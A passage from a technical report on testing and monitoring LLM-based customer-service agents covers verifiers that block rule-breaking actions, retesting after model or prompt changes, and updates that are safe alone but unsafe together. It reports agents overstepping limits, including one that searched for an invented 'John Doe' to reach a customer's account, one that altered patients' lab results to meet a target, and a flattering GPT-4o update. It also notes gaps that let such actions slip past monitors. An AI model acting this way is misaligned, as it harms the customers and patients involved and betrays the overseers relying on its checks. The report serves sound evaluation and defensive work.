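|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed, and if anything slightly raised the share they completed safely. The agents failed most tasks with or without it, and nearly all the tasks GPT-OSS-20B completed involved a violation.

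The most common violation was inventing an identifier, which happened in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run without a verifier, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The search gave it access to an account, and it completed the task. The verifier might not have stopped this search, because its prompt told it to approve every search for a customer's identity. The verifier intercepted 94% of rule-breaking proposals in GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, but that figure probably leaves out most invented identifiers, since so many of those runs contained them.

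Sah and colleagues emphasize more the agents' failure to recover after a block. With the verifier, GPT-OSS-20B completed about 21% of the airline tasks in which it was blocked or interrupted, and GLM-4-9B completed about 6% of such retail tasks. But these agents seldom succeeded even when nothing went wrong. Across all runs with some form of verifier, they completed 21.3% of tasks in that case, compared with 18.7% when the verifier rejected an action but no tool returned an error. One group's tasks may have been harder, but the small gap suggests that blocking alone did little harm. When a run had both a rejection and a tool error, the completion rate fell to 7.7%.

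The clearest cost was computing. Agents with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

Dantas and colleagues rate this evidence Very Low because it comes from one study that nobody has independently repeated. Larger models may also recover from blocks much better. But a similar gap between completing a task and completing it safely appears in a stronger model. ContrAgent's developers checked recorded runs of Claude 3.7, a 2025 model, on a later version of the benchmark. No monitor was blocking its actions in those runs. In each of three fields, the model got the right result on all four attempts for 25% to 60% of tasks, but it didn't complete any task all four times without breaking a procedural rule.

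### Helping the agent finish safely

Sah and colleagues propose a "strict grounding gate" to catch invented identifiers. The gate is ordinary code that rejects any identifier that didn't come from an earlier tool result. It would also have to accept details the customer supplied, or the agent could never make its first search. The gate would have stopped the search for John Doe without relying on a model's judgment. Sah and colleagues haven't tested it, and it wouldn't stop an agent from using a real identifier that belongs to another customer.

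They also recommend that the verifier send the agent instructions for its next step. ContrAgent does this with messages such as "call check_policy first". For the refund assistant, the message could be "Order 4417 has no authorisation. Request one, or pass the claim to a person." Such feedback doesn't always work. In ContrAgent's healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90% to 83% because the model didn't try again after receiving the message, although it could have.

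Sometimes the right outcome after a block is a refusal. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline runs, a customer wanted a full refund for a flight supposedly booked ten hours earlier, but the record showed that the booking was more than a day old. When the agent began to process the refund, the verifier blocked the refund. The agent then correctly explained the policy and transferred the customer to a person.

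The shop can estimate how a monitor would change its own results. Suppose that without one, the assistant completes 900 of 1,000 valid claims but breaks a rule on 200 of those 900, so it completes 700 safely. If a monitor blocks exactly those 200 violations, the safe total stays at 700 if the assistant never recovers from a block, and rises to 800 if it recovers half the time. Each harmless action wrongly blocked could lower that total. The shop should therefore test the monitor on valid claims as well as on attacks, and count the claims that the assistant completes without breaking a rule.

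## Checking again after a part changes

The shop's engineers tested one version of the refund assistant, and their results may not hold for a later one. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends testing an agent again after any change to its prompts, knowledge base, tools or model. Repeating every test would be expensive, so the engineers need to know which results still hold.

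| What changes | Evidence it invalidates | Evidence that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Almost every behavioural test, including failure rates, shared misses and safety margins | Rules enforced in code |
| Prompt | Tests of that stage, and of later stages if its output changes | Tests of earlier stages |
| Adapter | Tests of every merge that includes it, and of later stages if the output changes | Tests of other adapters that run in separate calls |
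| Tool | Proofs about its code, and the list of what the tools can do together | Tests of stages that never receive its results |
| Memory | Tests of every stage that reads it | Tests of stages that don't read it |

The shop would normally have to retrain both of its adapters for a new base model. The engineers may also have to replace the model that grades their tests. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that newer versions of models used to judge search results misjudged some results that older versions had judged correctly. A pipeline's score can therefore change even if only the grader has changed.

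The refund limit still holds when the base model is replaced, because its proof assumes nothing about the model. But the proof's conditions must still be met. For example, if the new model came with a built-in way to run code, the engineers would have to check again that the payment tool is the only way to move money.

A rule in code can also stay safe but stop being useful. If the new model writes "£60.00" where the old one wrote "60", and the payment tool rejects the new format, the limit still holds but no customer gets a refund. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) generates separate safety controls for each model because controls strict enough for one can block too many actions by another.

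### Replacing the base model

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, and changed only the model's name in the request. On the instruction-following questions, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 on average. But it did reliably worse on 8.3% of those questions and reliably better on 11.3%. A change counted as reliable if the success rate shifted by at least 20 points and by more than chance would explain.

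Across all the upgrades and benchmarks, between 12% and 24% of questions changed reliably. The share would probably be lower for easier tasks, because the researchers chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Some of the losses were only due to formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 at following instructions, but the gap almost vanished when the scoring code ignored small formatting differences.

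Newer models aren't reliably safer either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) put agents in 40 simulated jobs where breaking a rule would help them meet a target. In one, an agent altered patients' lab results to fill a clinical trial. The rate of serious violations rose from one model generation to the next in four product families and fell in five. With about 80 runs per model, some of those changes may be due to chance.

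Engineers could avoid a lot of testing if they could predict which answers an update will make worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict this from signals such as the new model's confidence. Some signals helped on some tasks, but none was best across all tasks and updates. They used small open models, and many of their signals require access to a model's internal calculations, which teams using commercial models won't have.

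Adapting to a new model also takes time. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio needed a couple of months the first time. Tursio later cut this to a couple of weeks with a fixed procedure of testing, repairing the prompts that failed, and testing again.

### Changes that passed their own tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. OpenAI had tested the combined model before release, but none of its evaluations measured flattery.

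Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from April 2026. The company instructed its coding agent to keep replies short, after several weeks of tests had found no problem. Together with other prompt changes, this made the agent worse at coding. Anthropic removed the instruction four days later, when a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

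An earlier change was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it also cleared the reasoning on every later turn. The bug affected only those sessions, and the change passed end-to-end tests.

### Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

These incidents don't show how much of the harm came from the combination, because neither company published results for each change alone and for all of them together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison. An agent's harness is everything around the model: its prompts, memory, skills (saved procedures) and tools. Some agents update their own harness as they work, for example by saving a lesson from a finished task.

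In one paper's introductory example, members of an authorised group can use any bank account on a list. An update to the prompt adds Bob to the group, and an update to the memory adds a new account to the list. Bob can use the new account only after both updates, so a review of either one alone would not reveal that he gains access.

The agents in the experiments used Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025. Existing methods generated the updates, and no attacker was involved. For each pair of updates to different parts of the harness, the researchers ran the same request with neither update, with each one alone and with both.

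A pair of updates was eligible only if the agent was safe without them and with each one alone, and could still do its task with either one alone. If the agent then broke a safety rule with both updates, the researchers examined the run for evidence that the combination had caused it. They tested groups of three in the same way, and required all seven smaller versions (no updates, each update alone and each pair) to be safe.

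| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Eligible triples | Unsafe only as a triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Too few to analyse | |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

A team that tested every update and every pair would still have accepted the 18 triples that failed.

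### Filtering, chance and a single model

The eligibility rule removed 443 of the 600 AgentDojo pairs and 171 of the 182 from Agent-SafetyBench. The researchers needed the rule to attribute a failure to the combination. The resulting rates apply only to updates that have already passed their own tests.

The choice of tests can greatly change a comparison between a system with and without an update. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had updated themselves failed 316 of 720 selected safety tests (44%), and the same agents without the updates failed none. Across all 3,435 candidate tests, the agents failed 32% with the updates and 24% without, a gap of 8 percentage points instead of 44.

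The 600 AgentDojo pairs are also repetitive. They combine 60 variants of one request, to calculate a refund, with only ten pairs of updates, all of which include the same tool. One pair of updates could account for all 22 failures. Zhang and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate how common such failures are in real systems.

Chance could explain some of the failures too. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of its runs, whichever updates it has. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 857 would be safe in the first three versions, because 0.95³ is 0.857. About 43 of those would fail in the fourth. The study's method would give a failure rate of 5%, even though the updates don't interact.

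Examining the runs should have excluded some of these cases, but Zhang and colleagues don't report running any version more than once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. One agent using Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4% with identical settings. At temperature 0, which is supposed to remove random choices, its score still varied between 19.8% and 25.2%. Running all four versions 20 times for each of the 43 pairs that failed would take 3,440 runs and show which failures recur.

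The rates may also be quite different for other models. Qwen3-32B is much weaker than the best current models, which might detect that Bob shouldn't use the account, or might be better at finding a way to use it. The study is good evidence that testing updates separately can miss dangerous combinations, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in the shop's own pipeline.

### How the combinations grow

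Suppose an agent has three kinds of part (memory, prompts and tools) and keeps 20 versions of each that could affect its actions. Taking at most one version of each kind, there are

- 3 × 20 × 20 = 1,200 pairs of different kinds, and
- 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 triples,

which makes 9,200 combinations. One more prompt adds 40 pairs (one for each memory and each tool) and 20 × 20 = 400 triples, or 440 new combinations. At 299 clean runs each, testing that single prompt would take 131,560 runs.

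The number of combinations grows this fast only if old versions stay in use, as saved memories and skills often do. If the shop keeps just one version of each kind, a new prompt creates three combinations: with the memory, with the tools and with both. Deleting versions that the pipeline no longer needs is therefore the easiest way to reduce testing.

### Testing every pair in six runs

When many options have to remain available, engineers can test several combinations in each run. A covering array is a list of test configurations that includes every combination of settings for every pair of options, or for every group of a chosen larger size. Suppose the shop has ten optional changes, each on or off. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible configurations, but six are enough to cover all the pairs.

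| Run | Changes switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each change is on in three of the last five runs, and no two changes are on in the same three. Any two changes are therefore on together at least once, since 3 + 3 is more than 5, and each is on at least once without the other. Both are off in the first run.

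The six runs can still miss a failure that occurs only when three changes are combined. For example, A, F and G are never all on in the same run. Ten options form 120 groups of three, as NIST (2019) calculates in a tutorial on the method, and 30 of those groups are never all on in any of these six runs. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives an array of 13 runs that covers every combination of settings for every group of three.

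*Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) cites research on ordinary software in which testing all pairs would find about 70% of faults and testing all groups of three about 90%. Those figures may not apply to language models. A model may also fail only occasionally, whereas an ordinary program usually gives the same result each time, so the engineers have to test each configuration repeatedly. At 299 runs each, the six configurations take 1,794 runs and the 13 take 3,887.

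### Checking only the combinations in use

Zhang and colleagues reduce the work in another way, by waiting until a combination is about to affect an action. They use a graph similar to the capability hypergraph for tools, except that it links versions of prompts, memories, skills and tools that may interact:

1. When a new version arrives, software combines it with versions nearby in the graph to propose possible interactions.
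2. A smaller language model, Qwen3-8B, discards the proposals that seem implausible.
3. While the agent runs, a monitor tracks which versions are active.
4. When every version in a listed interaction is active for the same action, the monitor checks that action before it takes effect.

The researchers compared this with two methods that test updates before accepting them. SHE retests the whole harness, while HarnessLens, from *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), repeats only the tasks relevant to the change. The table shows how many eligible pairs still led to an unsafe action.

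| Method | AgentDojo (157 pairs) | Agent-SafetyBench (11) | Agent Security Bench (1,243) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| SHE | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| HarnessLens | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Check every action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction graph | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of actions checked with the graph | 33.6% | 20.1% | 24.6% |

With the graph, at most 1.27% of eligible pairs still failed on each benchmark. That rate is low partly because most pairs were safe without any monitor. Three of the 43 original failures remained (about 7%), compared with one when the monitor checked every action. The graph added 20 to 33 seconds to each task, while checking every action added 81 to 140 seconds.

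The monitor can't check an interaction that is missing from the graph. The software proposes interactions from the graph's existing links, so it may miss an unfamiliar one, and Qwen3-8B may discard one that matters. The monitor also applied the benchmark's own safety rule to each action, so the results mainly show how well the graph works for deciding when to check.

The effect on usefulness is also unclear. With the graph, the agent completed its task for 55% to 63% of the eligible pairs, about the same as when the monitor checked every action. Zhang and colleagues don't give the completion rate without a monitor, so the monitor or the updates themselves may have caused some of the incomplete tasks.

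### A procedure for updates

Suppose the shop wants to change the decision model's prompt. Its engineers could do the following.

1. **Fix the version of every part.** They save the exact prompt text, adapter files, tool code and memory contents, and request a specific version of the base model where the provider offers one. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of a provider that updates a model without notice, so that a support agent gets worse although its owner has changed nothing. A small daily test can help to detect this.

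2. **Record which parts each result depends on.** *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends such a record for robots, with a rule that marks a result as out of date when a part it depends on changes. Here the new prompt would mark the decision model's failure rate, the redactor's rate on the decision model's drafts and all the end-to-end results. It wouldn't mark the extraction stage's rate or the proof of the refund limit.

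3. **Compare the old and new versions on saved cases.** *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes. Suppose the new prompt changes 60 of 1,000 saved decisions, while running the old prompt twice changes 25. Much of the difference may then be random, but staff can review all 60 to see whether any valid claims are now failing. For longer runs, *Chronicle* (2026) replays a recording with one part changed and the others held fixed, because simply running an agent again rarely reproduces a failure.

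4. **Retest the affected combinations.** If the shop is changing the prompt and a tool together, the engineers test neither change, each one alone and both, with repeated runs of each version. If there are too many changes for that, they can use a covering array, and test directly any group of three that could move money or send out personal data.

5. **Repeat a small end-to-end test.** They run 299 new emails through the assembled pipeline, and separately run the cases that caused trouble in the past. If there are no failures among the new emails, the usual 1% bound applies to the new version. They can then give it a small share of live emails first, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests, with a rule for when to restore the old version.

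The engineers should restore the saved versions of all the parts together. If they restore the old prompt but keep the notes the assistant saved under the new one, they will be running another untested combination.
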